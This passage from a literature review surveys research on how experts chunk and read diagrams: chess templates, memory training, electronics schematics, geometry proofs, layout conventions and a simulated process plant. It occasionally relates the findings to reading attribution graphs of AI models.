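A good match does not show that the participants learned these groups, because the drawing itself might suggest them. But after training on a single resistor, CHREST+ divided the same schematic into nine separate resistors, and after more training it divided it into two large parts. Since the drawing had not changed, the program's groups must depend on its training. The program was expected to produce the participants' groups only when trained on the same sequence as the participants, and with that training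 it matched them fairly well. Lane and colleagues conclude that the human groups were at least partly learned.

However, the researchers varied the training only for the program. All six people saw the same problems in the same order, and an untrained person might have divided the schematic the same way, because resistors in parallel usually sit next to each other on the page. The AVOW rules also favour finishing one parallel set before starting the next, since its boxes have to line up. A better test would train two groups of people on different sequences and then give both the same schematic. If their groupings differed as the program predicts, the drawing could not explain the difference. The study shows that learned chunks can account for how people divided one schematic, but it doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

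The order of training may also matter, because the program grows a different tree when the same examples arrive in a different order. Lane and colleagues see this as a natural source of differences between people. If this holds for diagrams in general, two people with equal experience could learn different chunks.

### Templates

Gobet and Simon came to think that chunks with fixed contents could not explain how much chess masters remember. In the original theory, a player holds labels for about seven chunks of at most four or five pieces each, and has no time during a short look to store anything new in long-term memory. Seven chunks of five pieces make 35 pieces, enough for one middle-game board but not two.

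Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, asked players to recall up to five boards, each shown for five seconds. Recall fell as the number of boards rose, but strong players still recalled more pieces than chunking theory allowed. They did better with longer gaps between boards. One master practised until he could rebuild nine boards with more than 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. At five pieces per chunk, he would have needed 32 chunk labels.

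Their solution was the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* gives an example that CHREST learned from master games. The core fixes the squares of 13 pieces. Some slots are for a particular square, such as the one where the white king usually stands, and others are for a type of piece, such as a white rook that could be in several places. For one board, the program filled five slots, so a single label stood for 18 pieces.

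Filling a slot is also fast. It takes a quarter of a second in the program, compared with two seconds to add details to an existing chunk and eight to add a new branch to the tree. A five-second look is too short to form a new chunk, but long enough to fill several slots. This fits how quickly strong players take in a board. Masters who saw a real position for one second recalled about 71% of it, while class A players recalled about 25% and needed about 30 seconds to do as well.

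A player who used one template per board could remember several boards with only a few labels. Nine boards would still need nine labels, more than short-term memory seems to hold, so the master had probably stored some in long-term memory. Gobet and Simon's theory allows for this, because eight seconds is enough to learn a new route to an existing template. The theory also explains why longer gaps between boards helped.

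A template needs a core that looks the same every time, and some expert knowledge has no such core. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang's argument that familiar patterns explain only part of chess experts' memory. Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop obstructed by several of its own pawns on the same colour of square. Two boards can each have a bad bishop without looking obviously alike. Similarly, in schematics, a rectifier with one diode does the same job as one with four, but a template whose core is a diamond of four diodes fits only the second.

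### What practice costs

At eight seconds per chunk, a chess master's 50,000 chunks would take only 111 hours to store. Chess players need nearly a decade of training to reach professional level, so storing chunks can't take up most of that time. Players also have to see each pattern often enough, and presumably have to learn how to respond to it.

*In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) followed two psychology students who did not know the rules of chess. In each of 15 sessions, the students studied 20 positions for a minute and a half each, rebuilding every one from memory, and then took a test in which they saw each position for five seconds. Their recall of real positions in the test followed a power function of the number of sessions $N$, roughly $18N^{0.24}$ per cent for one student and $18N^{0.32}$ for the other. Both started at about 18% and reached about 35% and 42% respectively.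 Their recall of random positions hardly improved.

Curves like these flatten quickly. If they continued, one student would need about 130 sessions to double the score from the fifteenth session, and the other would need about 270.

The gains came from larger chunks. One student's largest chunk per board grew from about four pieces to eight, and the other's from about six to nine. The number of chunks nearly always stayed at three or fewer. CHREST, trained on the same positions, produced similar recall scores after storing about 4,800 chunks in one run and 5,800 in the other, and just over 100 templates in each. The evidence that the students had templates is weaker. During training, about half of their groups of four or more pieces matched one of the program's templates, but most of the matching pieces belonged to the fixed core. A template differs from a large chunk only in having slots,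 and one student placed hardly any pieces where the program had them.

The students built these chunks without knowing how the pieces move. Gobet and Jackson also cite a 1990 study by Anders Ericsson and Mary Harris, who trained a novice until she recalled real positions as well as a master. Recall can evidently improve a great deal without the understanding that normally goes with it.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how SF, a student with an average memory, practiced recalling digits. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. Over two years and more than 250 hours of practice, the longest list he could repeat grew from 7 digits to about 80.

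On the fourth day, SF said he had reached his limit. The next day he began coding digits as running times, and his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, so he could remember 3492 as a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record. He later used ages and dates for digits that didn't form a plausible running time. To test whether the codes mattered, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists with no possible running times, and his score fell by 20%. It rose by 27% when every group could be a running time.

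Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, describe a woman who coded digits as dates and times of day. She improved as fast as SF at first but got stuck at about 18 digits, or four coded groups, because she was trying to hold all her codes in short-term memory. She gave up after about 100 hours. SF instead arranged his codes in a hierarchy, with three or four digits to a group, a few groups to a larger group, and a further level above that. Chase and Ericsson call this a retrieval structure, a fixed set of places in long-term memory where a person can file items and find them again. When they named a group and asked SF for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds if both belonged to the same larger group and 10.1 seconds if they did not.

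The third mechanism was speed. SF had largely finished developing his codes and hierarchy after 100 hours, but his score kept rising. Chase and Ericsson think he was getting faster at storing and finding groups, though they say they have less evidence for this than for the other two mechanisms.

SF's short-term memory does not seem to have grown, since he never put more than three or four groups together without adding a level to the hierarchy. A hierarchy with four items at each of three levels has room for 64 groups, so a similar one might help someone read a graph with hundreds of nodes. But SF only had to recite his groups of digits in order, while someone reading a graph must also work out how the groups affect one another.

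Very little of the skill carried over to other material. After three months of practice with digits, SF could still repeat only about six consonants. A second runner, DD, learned SF's system and reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, but his memory for letters did not improve either. In one sign of transfer, SF used his hierarchy to recall a list of 14 names perfectly. His way of organizing items may therefore be more general than the codes, although a single list is weak evidence.

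Chase and Ericsson chose DD because he was another exceptional runner, so the 250 hours don't include the years both men spent learning what running times mean. A researcher new to attribution graphs would have to learn both what the features mean and what patterns they form. If the patterns behave like SF's codes, practice on one model's graphs will help with another model's only where the same patterns occur.

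## Reasoning with functional groups: technicians and geometry problem solvers

A trainee could practise redrawing schematics until he made almost no mistakes and still not know how to repair anything. Geiselman, Samet and Wickens (1983) gave this reason for moving away from memory experiments in *Mental Representation of Circuit Diagrams*. They were in the second year of a three-year project for the US Office of Naval Research on the knowledge that lets experienced technicians find faults in complicated equipment.

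In the first year, technicians of different skill levels had rebuilt schematics and divided them into groups. Skill clearly affected speed and errors, but it showed little effect on how people organised a drawing, because people of similar skill varied so much. Geiselman and colleagues suspect that well-drawn schematics hide the difference, because grouping by position and grouping by function give the same result. Egan and Schwartz had avoided this by using invented groups. Geiselman and colleagues instead gave people a problem to solve with the schematic in front of them.

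### What a technician knows about a device

They sort a technician's knowledge into three classes. Structural and functional knowledge, which they treat as one class, covers how a device is built and what its parts do. Prototypical knowledge covers what devices of a given type have in common. Procedural knowledge covers ways of testing or changing a device.

A filter capacitor in a power supply can illustrate all three kinds of knowledge. Knowing that it smooths the voltage is structural and functional knowledge. Knowing that power supplies usually have a filter after the rectifier is prototypical. Knowing where to measure the voltage to check whether the capacitor has failed is procedural.

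The chunks described in the recall experiments belong mostly to prototypical knowledge. Geiselman and colleagues think this knowledge lets a technician replace a group of components with a single item and fill in the parts that a half-recognised device should have. They expected skilled technicians to differ from others mainly in procedural knowledge. But procedures depend on the other two classes of knowledge, which the researchers did not measure separately in the second year's participants, so a technician who solved a problem might have had better procedures or might just have known more about the parts.

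### Repairing, altering and completing

The participants were 12 students from electronics trade schools in Los Angeles and 9 working technicians with an average of five years' experience. Each person did three tasks, once with an analog device and once with a digital one, and thought aloud throughout. In the first task, they had to find and correct an error in the schematic from a description of the symptoms. In the second, they had to change what a working device did. In the third, they had to supply a missing functional unit that made the device do a stated job. The third task is more demanding than Egan and Schwartz's construction task, which supplied the wires.

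One of the researchers, without knowing who was an expert, sorted the transcripts into four methods: following a plan with goals ("directed"), dropping one plan for a better one ("re-directed"), giving a snap answer ("immediate"), and trial and error.

| Task | Workable solutions, experts / novices | Trial and error, experts / novices | Minutes of study before starting, experts / novices |
|---|---|---|---|
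| Find and fix an error | 50% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 3.2 / 3.3 |
| Change the function | 100% / 20% | 17% / 50% | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Complete the device | 75% / 25% | 17% / 40% | 5.2 / 2.7 |

Experts did better on all three tasks. They also worked from a plan more often, with 84% of their transcripts in the directed or re-directed categories, compared with 56% for novices. The tables probably leave out some attempts, because nine experts with two attempts each would make 18 attempts, and 75% of 18 is not a whole number.

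In the repair task, novices worked from a plan nearly as often as experts, probably because trade schools teach fault-finding, but they fixed far fewer devices. An orderly method evidently didn't make up for what they didn't know about the parts, so experts may not differ from novices mainly in method.

Also, the times only partly support the report's claim that novices start on a problem before they understand the device. The claim held when novices had to complete a device, but in the other two tasks they studied the schematic for as long as the experts did.

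Experts used those minutes to divide the schematic into parts, label the important ones, and trace the signal through the device, noting what happened to it along the way. Novices looked around without much of a method. Once they started on a solution, experts made one change at a time and followed its effects through the device before making the next. Novices rarely did this, and sometimes never traced the effect of their whole solution.

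So experts group components when they reason, as well as when they recall a drawing. That doesn't show that the grouping helped, since the experts also had more education and practice than the novices. Geiselman and colleagues planned a third-year experiment that would have tested this. Before starting a problem, some novices would answer questions, including which components act together as a unit such as an amplifier or a counter. Others would spend the time listing the parts or redrawing the layout. If only the first group improved, familiarity with the drawing could not be the reason.

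### Handing students the groups

Satchwell (1996), in *Using Functional Flow Diagrams to Enhance Technical Systems Understanding*, tested a related idea by giving students diagrams that already showed the functional groups. A functional flow diagram shows the essential parts of a system as labelled blocks, with arrows for the flows or actions between them. It leaves out components that a reader can ignore and still follow the main process. Some displays for industrial plants also show functions directly.

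The students were at the University of Illinois and spent four weeks learning the electrical systems of a small aircraft from a training manual with 39 schematics. Twenty of them used an experimental version with a flow diagram before each schematic. Another 14 had the schematics alone.

In the third week, Satchwell found that at least six of those 14 had seen the flow diagrams. Some of them shared rooms with students in the other group, and the diagrams' peculiar layouts had started to appear in their work. He replaced the control group with ten students who had taken the same course in 1991. They had similar test scores, grades and mechanical aptitude, but they came from an earlier class.

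Satchwell tested students after each of the four units on how the system was built, what its parts did, and how a change in one part affected others. Students with flow diagrams averaged 10.75 on the questions about what the parts did, against 8.10 for students without them. The two groups did not differ reliably on the other two kinds of question or on the total score.

| Ability | With flow diagrams | Schematics only | Reliable difference |
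|---|---|---|---|
| Relating input, process and output | 0.83 | 0.62 | yes |
| Identifying symbols | 0.91 | 0.75 | yes |
| Predicting what will happen | 0.76 | 0.63 | yes |
| Recalling earlier material | 0.78 | 0.76 | no |
| Identifying relationships and patterns | 0.78 | 0.76 | no |
| Tracing a path through a diagram | 0.74 | 0.83 | yes |

The gain in prediction is the most relevant here because those questions required students to reason, for example about what a running generator would do if somebody activated the starter switch. But the students with flow diagrams were worse at tracing a path, as Satchwell had expected. Students with only schematics got more practice at it because they had to trace paths repeatedly to understand the system. Ready-made groups seem to have made it easier to see what the system did but harder to follow individual connections, and a person looking for a broken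 wire needs to do both.

After each unit, students also arranged cards with the names of parts into a map of the system. The two groups' maps were about equally close to an expert's. But when Satchwell counted the wrong connections that at least half of a group had made, he found 3 for the students with flow diagrams and 34 for the others. This comparison is unfair to the smaller group, because a wrong connection counted if five of its ten students made it, while the larger group needed ten of twenty.

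An earlier study by Satchwell and S. D. Johnson had found higher total scores for students with flow diagrams. These students did better at understanding how parts affect one another, but no better at understanding what the parts do. The later study did not reproduce that pattern. It was also not an independent test, because the ten borrowed students were the earlier study's control group. If they happened to be weak, both studies would have overstated the benefit. Students with flow diagrams also had more material to study, so the extra explanation might have helped them whether or not it grouped parts by function.

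Satchwell suggests that students who learn with flow diagrams may become better at finding faults, but the experiment did not test this.

### Seven written steps and two planned ones

Geometry makes it easier to see what a group contributes to reasoning, because the steps of a proof can be counted. In *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, Koedinger and Anderson (1989) studied five skilled people who thought aloud while planning proofs: two mathematics graduate students, two psychology researchers with a lot of experience in geometry, and a high school geometry teacher.

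One of their problems starts with a triangle ABC and a line from B to a point D on side AC. The angle ADB is a right angle, and BD divides the angle at B in half. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A full proof takes seven steps.

| Written step | Reason | In one expert's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AC is perpendicular to BD | They meet at a right angle | mentioned |
| 2. Angles ADB and CDB are equal | Perpendicular lines make equal angles on both sides | skipped |
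| 3. Angles ABD and CBD are equal | BD bisects the angle at B | skipped |
| 4. BD is equal to itself | Both triangles share this side | skipped |
| 5. Triangles ABD and CBD are congruent, meaning they have the same shape and size | Two angles and the side between them match | mentioned |
| 6. AD and DC are equal | They are matching sides of congruent triangles | skipped |
| 7. D is the midpoint of AC | It divides AC into equal parts | skipped |

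The expert planned this in two steps and 13 seconds. He read that ADB was a right angle and remarked that the lines were perpendicular "on both sides". Then he read that BD bisected the angle at B and said he was done. He had not yet looked at what he was supposed to prove, but when he did, he already knew it was true, because he knew the two triangles were congruent and so all their matching parts were equal.

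Koedinger and Anderson explain this with diagram configurations, their term for familiar geometric figures that an expert recognises as wholes. One is a pair of triangles that share a side. An expert who recognises it also retrieves one fact about the whole figure, that the triangles are congruent, and five facts about its parts. In this problem, the five are that AB equals CB, AD equals CD, the angles at A and C are equal, the two halves of the angle at B are equal, and the two angles at D are equal.

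The expert also knows which pairs of these five facts are enough to establish the other three. Six of the ten possible pairs are enough. Each of the other four combines a side with an angle that doesn't lie between that side and BD, which in general does not fix the shape of a triangle. The expert was given that the two halves of the angle at B were equal, and once he had inferred that the lines were perpendicular, he knew that the angles at D were equal too. Those two equalities form one of the six pairs, so the other three facts followed at once.

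A drawing helps with this because it often displays information that a reader would have to compute from sentences, as Larkin and Simon (1987) argue in general terms in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Anybody can see in a drawing that triangles ABD and CBD share a side, while someone with only a list of sentences would have to notice that BD appears in both names.

### How a program uses the configurations

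Koedinger and Anderson wrote a program, DC, that plans proofs this way. It looks for configurations in the diagram, marks the facts given in the problem, and then keeps establishing configurations for which it has enough facts until it reaches the goal.

Configurations make the search smaller because they leave fewer options at each step. For one of Koedinger and Anderson's harder problems, the shortest written proof had seven steps, and a program that tried all possible proofs in order of length would have had to consider more than a million intermediate states. The shortest plan using configurations had three steps, and the same kind of search visited at most eight states. Koedinger and Anderson point out that most of the work is done once the program has recognised the configurations.

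DC recognises configurations by their appearance, so it can pick out one that only looks right. If an accurate drawing happens to show two triangles of the same size, the program will pair them even when nothing in the problem makes them congruent. This does no harm, because the program treats the triangles as congruent only after it has established one of the sufficient sets of facts stored with the configuration.

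### Which steps experts skip

The researchers collected 12 transcripts, four from people who each solved one problem and eight from one person who solved eight problems. For each step of each finished proof, they checked whether the person had mentioned it while planning and whether the program, DC, predicted that they would. DC should predict that experts mention the main fact about a configuration and skip the rest. Its predictions were right for 80 of the 97 steps, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

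The number 97 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since most of the transcripts came from one person. The researchers also developed the program from think-aloud reports by skilled people, so a fair amount of agreement was to be expected. The study included no novices, so it can't show that skipping steps this way comes with skill.

They argue against two simpler explanations. One is that experts plan with looser versions of the ordinary rules, ignoring details they can check later. Planning this way should sometimes produce a plan that doesn't work, but these experts' plans never contained anything they could not prove.

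An alternative explanation, that practice merges steps that often follow one another into one larger step, doesn't account for why experts skip the particular steps that DC predicts. Soar and ACT*, an earlier version of ACT-R, merge steps in this way. Experts who had built the larger steps from small ones should also have been able to supply the small ones when needed, but sometimes they couldn't do so immediately. This last point is weaker than the others, because people forget rules they seldom use, and perhaps only the teacher regularly wrote out school proofs.

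The same program may also account for some of what geometry experts remember. *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks* (1990), in which Koedinger and Anderson describe the model at greater length, presents the configurations as a step towards a single explanation of why experts solve problems better, remember a problem's state better, and can work forward from the given facts on easy problems. The transcripts, however, are evidence about planning, not memory.

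Other work on geometry suggests that a familiar grouping can also get in the way. Ohlsson (1990), in *Restructuring in Geometry*, searched 52 think-aloud transcripts for moments when people who were stuck found a new way forward. They seem to have done so by dividing up the diagram differently.

In *Augmented Proof*, Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2025) used the configurations to organise the layout of written proofs. Secondary school students who read proofs in this layout reasoned more accurately, and were better at finding and correcting mistakes, than students who read them in the usual two columns. Because the researchers varied the layout that students received, this comes closer to testing whether the configurations help than anything in the original study. However, the students were reading proofs written by someone else, which is easier than planning a proof.

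### Chunks that carry consequences

A chunk can make a figure easier to remember without reducing the number of steps needed to reason about it. Suppose a student remembers the two triangles as one familiar shape but knows nothing else about them. He can redraw the figure from memory as well as the expert can, but he still needs all seven steps because he has to take the shape apart before he can infer anything from it. The expert needs two steps because he remembers, along with the shape, the facts that follow from it and the conditions for using them.

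It is hard to tell these kinds of chunk apart with recall tests. The two psychology students who practised with Gobet and Jackson built large chunks of chess pieces without knowing how the pieces move, so their chunks could only have compressed the board. By contrast, according to David Kieras of the University of Michigan, training materials in practical electronics present common simple circuits, each with a diagram and an explanation, and then combine them into more complex ones.

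The consequences stored with a chunk are less certain in electronics than in geometry. Congruent triangles always have equal sides, but a filter smooths the voltage only while its components work. A technician looking for a fault can't assume that they do, so he uses what the filter should do to decide what to measure, and then measures it. This is probably why the experts in Geiselman and colleagues' study traced the effect of each change instead of relying on the name of the part.

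A reader of an attribution graph who groups twenty features under the label "Paris" has fewer items to remember. The label saves reasoning steps only if the reader also knows how such a group affects later nodes and how to check that it has this effect on the prompt being studied.

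## Layout conventions and learning where to look

A technician has to find the filter in a schematic before he can use what he knows about filters, and how quickly he finds it depends partly on how the schematic is drawn. The rules of the notation fix what each symbol means and which points a wire connects, but the person drawing the schematic decides where each symbol goes, and skilled readers get information from those decisions. For example, a capacitor drawn right beside a rectifier probably works with it, although no rule gives distance any meaning. In *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues call this secondary notation, which they define as the use of layout and other informal cues to express structure.

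### Two drawings of one power supply

The schematic of a small power supply has seven symbols: an alternating-current source, four rectifier diodes, a filter capacitor, and a resistor representing the load (the device being powered). Wires connect them at only four electrical points, which are the two ends of the source (P and Q), the positive output, and ground. The table describes two ways of drawing this circuit.

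| Part | What it connects | Conventional drawing | Unconventional drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | P and Q | left edge | middle of the page |
| Four diodes | P and Q to the positive output, ground to P and Q | a diamond just right of the source | one near each corner |
| Capacitor | positive output and ground | upright, just right of the diamond | on its side, below the source |
| Load | positive output and ground | upright, at the right edge | left edge |
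| Positive wire | two diodes, the capacitor and the load | along the top | along the bottom |

Both drawings show the same circuit, and a program that listed the connections would produce the same list from either. A technician should recognise the diamond in the first drawing at a glance, but in the second he has to follow wires from corner to corner to discover that the four diodes form a ring.

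The capacitor and the load connect the same two points, so swapping them on the page has no electrical effect. Engineers still put the capacitor first, and a technician who knows this convention can use it to guess missing symbols, as in Egan and Schwartz's construction task.

Conventional schematics follow the advice in *How To Draw Schematic Diagrams*, an appendix to Horowitz and Hill's textbook *The Art of Electronics* (1989). They recommend running signals from left to right, putting positive voltages at the top, and leaving blank space between functional areas. They also recommend drawing familiar functional units in their customary shapes, because readers otherwise won't easily recognise the function. They show an "awful" and a "good" schematic of the same circuit, and call the awful one almost impossible to understand. They had seen every one of its faults in professional drawings.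 Their advice comes from engineering experience, and they did not measure how much slower people read the awful version.

### Designers and programmers

To study how professionals use layout, Marian Petre and Thomas Green interviewed five engineers, each with over ten years' experience of digital electronic design, who demonstrated their design software and talked through how they worked. Oberlander (1995) summarises their findings in *Grice for graphics*. In a schematic, a line shows that two parts connect, so placing parts near each other can show that they belong together. In text, a writer has to use position for both purposes or add cross-references.

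Some of the engineers' other remarks help to explain why they cared about this. Their software let them follow a wire through a design but was poor at searching by function, so they had no comparable way to find, say, every filter. If the filters sat in recognisable groups, an engineer could look for them by eye. Keeping the groups tidy took effort, though, because anyone who moved a group had to re-establish its connections.

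Interviews show what designers do with layout, but not whether it helps anyone read a schematic. Petre and Green studied reading in papers published in 1993 and 1995, after an experiment with Bellamy on LabVIEW, a programming language in which the user wires boxes together into something somewhat like a circuit diagram. In the experiment, they compared LabVIEW's two ways of drawing conditional logic with two ways of writing it as text. They asked people either what a program would do under given conditions or which conditions would produce a given action. People took twice as long to answer from the diagrams.

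Petre and Green argued that much of a diagram's readability comes from secondary notation, and that people have to learn to use it. They based this on observations of expert electronics designers and novice LabVIEW programmers at work. The designers tended to use similar strategies, chosen to suit the type of question, while the programmers were inconsistent and some switched strategy mid-task. The designers also recognised and used spatial groupings, which the programmers seemed unaware of.

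The two groups differed in notation as well as experience. Electronics had standard symbols by about 1900, and its drawing conventions had decades to settle before LabVIEW existed. The programmers may have ignored the groupings because LabVIEW diagrams had fewer reliable ones. Comparing experts and novices on the same schematics would have shown whether the difference came from experience or notation.

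In a study covered by Blackwell and colleagues' review, Curtis and colleagues gave professional Fortran programmers documentation in nine formats, which combined three kinds of wording or symbols with three spatial arrangements. The choice of wording or symbols made a consistent difference, while the arrangement had only small effects, mostly where the task depended on the order in which a program carries out its steps. The study tests Petre and Green's claim only indirectly, because its formats were fixed and secondary notation consists of choices a designer makes freely.

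The more favourable evidence comes from Baroth and Hartsough, who had two teams build the same system over three months, one in LabVIEW and one in the textual language C. The LabVIEW team got much further. Baroth and Hartsough credited better communication with their customers, who were engineers and scientists used to circuit diagrams. A comparison of two teams is weak evidence, and the account comes from enthusiasts. But if they are right about the cause, people used to reading schematics found LabVIEW easy to follow.

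### Seeing a group and knowing what it means

Winn (1991), in *Learning from Maps and Diagrams*, reviews evidence that people group nearby marks automatically, before they interpret them. A boundary line has a similar effect, and is enough to make people put two close neighbours in different groups. So the LabVIEW programmers very probably saw clusters on the screen, but they seem to have lacked the habit of treating a cluster as a clue to what its parts do. *Diagrams as Tools in the Design of Information Systems* notes that experienced readers often think a diagram is obvious because the information is "there", while novices still have to learn to use it.

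The size of a drawing affects what people notice first. Winn describes experiments in which people looked for a target letter in a display where small letters formed one large letter. They found a large target faster when the display spanned six degrees of the visual field or less (about 6 cm at a distance of 60 cm), and a small one faster when it spanned more than nine degrees (about 9 cm). Most schematics are bigger than that, so if the result carries over from letters, readers will take in details before the overall arrangement. This may be why Petre and Green's engineers valued being able to zoom out.

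Elaborate symbols can have the same effect. Winn found that people new to circuit diagrams were worse at remembering where the components were when the diagram showed them as icons instead of labelled boxes. He thinks the effort of telling the icons apart drew their attention away from the arrangement.

Knowledge of the subject also changes where people look. Canham and Hegarty, citing earlier work by Richard Lowe, say that novices attend to whatever stands out most on a weather map, while experts attend to the features that matter to the subject. That comparison can't show that knowledge is the cause, since meteorologists may differ from other people in other ways. Hegarty, Canham and Fabrikant (2010), in *Thinking About the Weather*, therefore recorded the same people's eye fixations before and after they learned the relevant principles of meteorology. In three experiments they also varied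 how strongly the useful information stood out on the map, and found that the effect of a map's design depended on what its reader knew. A designer who tests a display only on beginners, or only on experts, could therefore misjudge how well it works for the other group.

### Weather maps

Lowe studied how people organise the marks on a weather map as well as where they look. In *Background knowledge and the construction of a situational representation from a diagram* (1996), meteorologists and non-meteorologists sorted cards showing the graphic elements of an Australian weather map. They sorted in three stages, forming groups within larger groups. A cluster analysis, which finds items that people tend to put together, showed that meteorologists and non-meteorologists sorted on fundamentally different bases. Lowe attributes the difference to background knowledge, which a reader needs to turn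 the marks into a picture of the weather they represent.

In an earlier study, *Diagram prediction and higher order structures in mental representation*, Lowe showed a weather map to people with and without training in meteorology and asked them to draw the next day's map. As in the construction task with schematics, nobody could rely on memory of the finished drawing. The two groups spaced and aligned the marks differently, and the untrained group's arrangements made no particular sense as weather.

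These results support the idea that experts know which arrangements are likely, much as chess masters do. They are weaker evidence about secondary notation, because the position of a mark on a weather map is part of its literal meaning and isn't chosen to help the reader. Meteorologists could learn which arrangements are likely from the weather itself, whereas technicians learn where a filter should go largely from other people's drawings.

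### Eighteen students and a timer

Novices can know the symbols and still get a schematic wrong. In *Spatial cognitive processes involved in electronic circuit interpretation and translation*, Pule and Attard gave 18 students aged 15 and 16, at a secondary school in Malta, the schematic of a timer that makes two small lights flash. The students had to plan the device on stripboard, a thin board with copper strips and holes for soldering components, using software that shows each component as it really looks.

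Every student chose the right components in the right number, and nobody misread a symbol. All the errors were in the connections. Pule and Attard checked 15 connections for each student, and about 68% were correct across the class.

| Part of the timer | Connections checked per student | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Loop through the two lights | 7 | 81% |
| Chip to the positive supply and ground | 3 | 63% |
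| Resistor and capacitor that set the timing | 5 | 53% |

The students also copied the look of the schematic far more than they needed to. Pule and Attard drew one circle around the components of the lights and another around the timing components, and compared the diameters. The lights circle was 1.67 times as wide as the timing circle on the schematic, and on average 1.65 times as wide on the students' boards. These distances don't affect how the device works. Someone with experience would arrange a real board to suit other needs, such as letting heat escape or leaving room for measurements.

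Some of the wiring errors look like a schematic convention applied in the wrong place. Pin 1 of the timer chip goes to ground and pin 4 to the positive supply, but some students swapped these connections. Nearly all of them had placed the chip with pin 1 at the top of its side and pin 4 at the bottom. The schematic showed the positive supply along the top, as Horowitz and Hill recommend, but chip makers don't number pins to match. A student who expected positive at the top would make exactly this mistake. Pule and Attard give a similar but more general explanation, that the chip's geometry influenced students more than the meaning of its pins.

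One of their two explanations for the poor result on the timing components is that the two connections students made most reliably there ran straight down the page, while the other three branched off to the side. Branching can't fully explain the result, because the light loop also has a side branch, from the chip to the point between two resistors, and the overall figure for that loop implies that 17 of the 18 students got it right. Only seven and eight students got the two branches from the timing components to pins 6 and 2 right.

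Their second explanation, reading direction, fits this better. The path from the chip to the timing components runs right to left, opposite to how Western readers scan a diagram with no obvious starting point. But the two parts also differ in function and in how many wires meet at one place, and one schematic isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

The study had other limits. Pule and Attard used the class that was available, and one person did all the analysis. They deliberately drew the schematic in clear groups, so they can't show how much worse the students would have done with a careless drawing. They also didn't test whether the students understood how the timer works, so the 68% measures only the copying of connections, which the students found hard even from a helpful layout.

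### When the two sides share the conventions

A skilled reader assumes that whoever made a drawing placed things for a reason. Oberlander compares this to conversation, using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume speakers are cooperative and so infer more than the words strictly mean. For example, someone who hears "I walked into a house" will infer that it wasn't the speaker's own house.

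Marks and Reiter applied the same idea to diagrams in 1990, when they built a program that lays out networks automatically. One of their examples shows the disks and queues of a computer's storage system. If the program draws one queue with a different line width and leaves a gap between two sets of disks, the drawing still has the right parts and connections, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the queue is special and that the disks form two groups. Marks and Reiter therefore tried to make the program reject layouts that lead to such mistakes.

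Petre's *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) concludes that textual and visual programs differ in effectiveness mainly because only some representations support the conventions experts expect. A convention therefore helps only when the person drawing follows it and the reader knows it. A careful layout didn't help the LabVIEW programmers, who didn't look for groupings. Arbitrary placement may mislead experts more than beginners, because a beginner who traces every wire won't draw conclusions from the spacing. If a program places the nodes of an attribution graph by a rule the graph's readers don't know, someone used to schematics could easily see functional units where there are none.

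## Recalling a simulated process plant with and without its functions on display

A layout can hint that a group of symbols works together, but a display can also show directly what the parts achieve. Vicente tested whether showing this helps people follow a simulated heating plant. Engineers and people without technical training watched the plant on two displays, one showing only its components and the other also showing what the components were doing together. After each sequence, they recalled the state of the plant and said what, if anything, had gone wrong. The study measured both recall and something closer to understanding in the same people.

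### Two reservoirs and two displays

In the simulation, two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs. Each stream has a pump and three valves. An operator would have to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C, with enough water in both to meet an outside demand.

The component display showed 16 values: the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, and the temperature, volume and demand of each reservoir. The functional display showed those 16 and 18 more, such as the flow through each valve and the water and energy entering each reservoir.

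Someone with only the component display has to work out the added values. Suppose, with invented settings, that the first valve in a stream is open to 8 units and the two valves after it, one for each reservoir, are open to 6 and 4. The later valves could pass 10 units, but the first lets through only 8. The stream divides in proportion to the later valves, so the first reservoir receives

$$8 \times \frac{6}{6+4} = 4.8$$

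units. The viewer then has to repeat this for the other stream, add the two flows, and compare the total with the demand to know whether the reservoir should be filling or emptying.

The functional display did this with a drawing like a funnel. The width at the top represented the inflow and the width at the bottom the outflow, so a wider bottom meant the water level should fall. If the widths matched but the level fell, the reservoir was probably leaking.

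### Normal, faulty and random trials

The 12 experts were graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering who had taken, on average, nearly six physics courses and about five in thermodynamics or related subjects. They knew the theory but were not experienced operators, because Vicente wanted people who could not diagnose a fault just by recognising a familiar picture on the screen. The 12 novices were graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering. On a 20-question test about the plant, the experts averaged 14.7 and the novices 9.6.

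Everyone used each display for two sessions, and half of each group started with the functional one. A session had ten sequences of 25 to 30 seconds. The plant worked normally in two of them, and three contained a single fault (a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water). The other five were random. Vicente made these by taking the course of each variable from a meaningful sequence but combining courses from different sequences, so that the plant as a whole broke the laws of physics. He treated the first session with each display as practice and analysed only the second.

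After each sequence, people set 34 bars on a screen to the values they thought the variables had at the end. They set all 34 even after using the component display, which did not show 18 of the variables. Vicente scored each answer by its distance from the true value, as a share of the variable's scale.

He also scored whether the answers agreed with one another, using nine kinds of equation that hold when the plant works normally. For example, the water entering a reservoir equals the sum of the flows from the two streams. If the true flows were 6 and 2, totaling 8, someone who recalled 4, 3 and 7 would satisfy the equation with every value wrong, while someone who recalled 6, 2 and 5 would break it despite having two values right.

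### What the experts remembered

Experts recalled the variables more accurately than novices in all three kinds of trial, and their lead shrank as the plant's behaviour became less lawful. The last column of the table converts the lead to degrees on the plant's 50-degree temperature scale.

| Trial | Experts' lead, as a share of the scale | Equivalent on the temperature scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.3% | 2.6 degrees |
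| Fault | 3.0% | 1.5 degrees |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.8 degrees |

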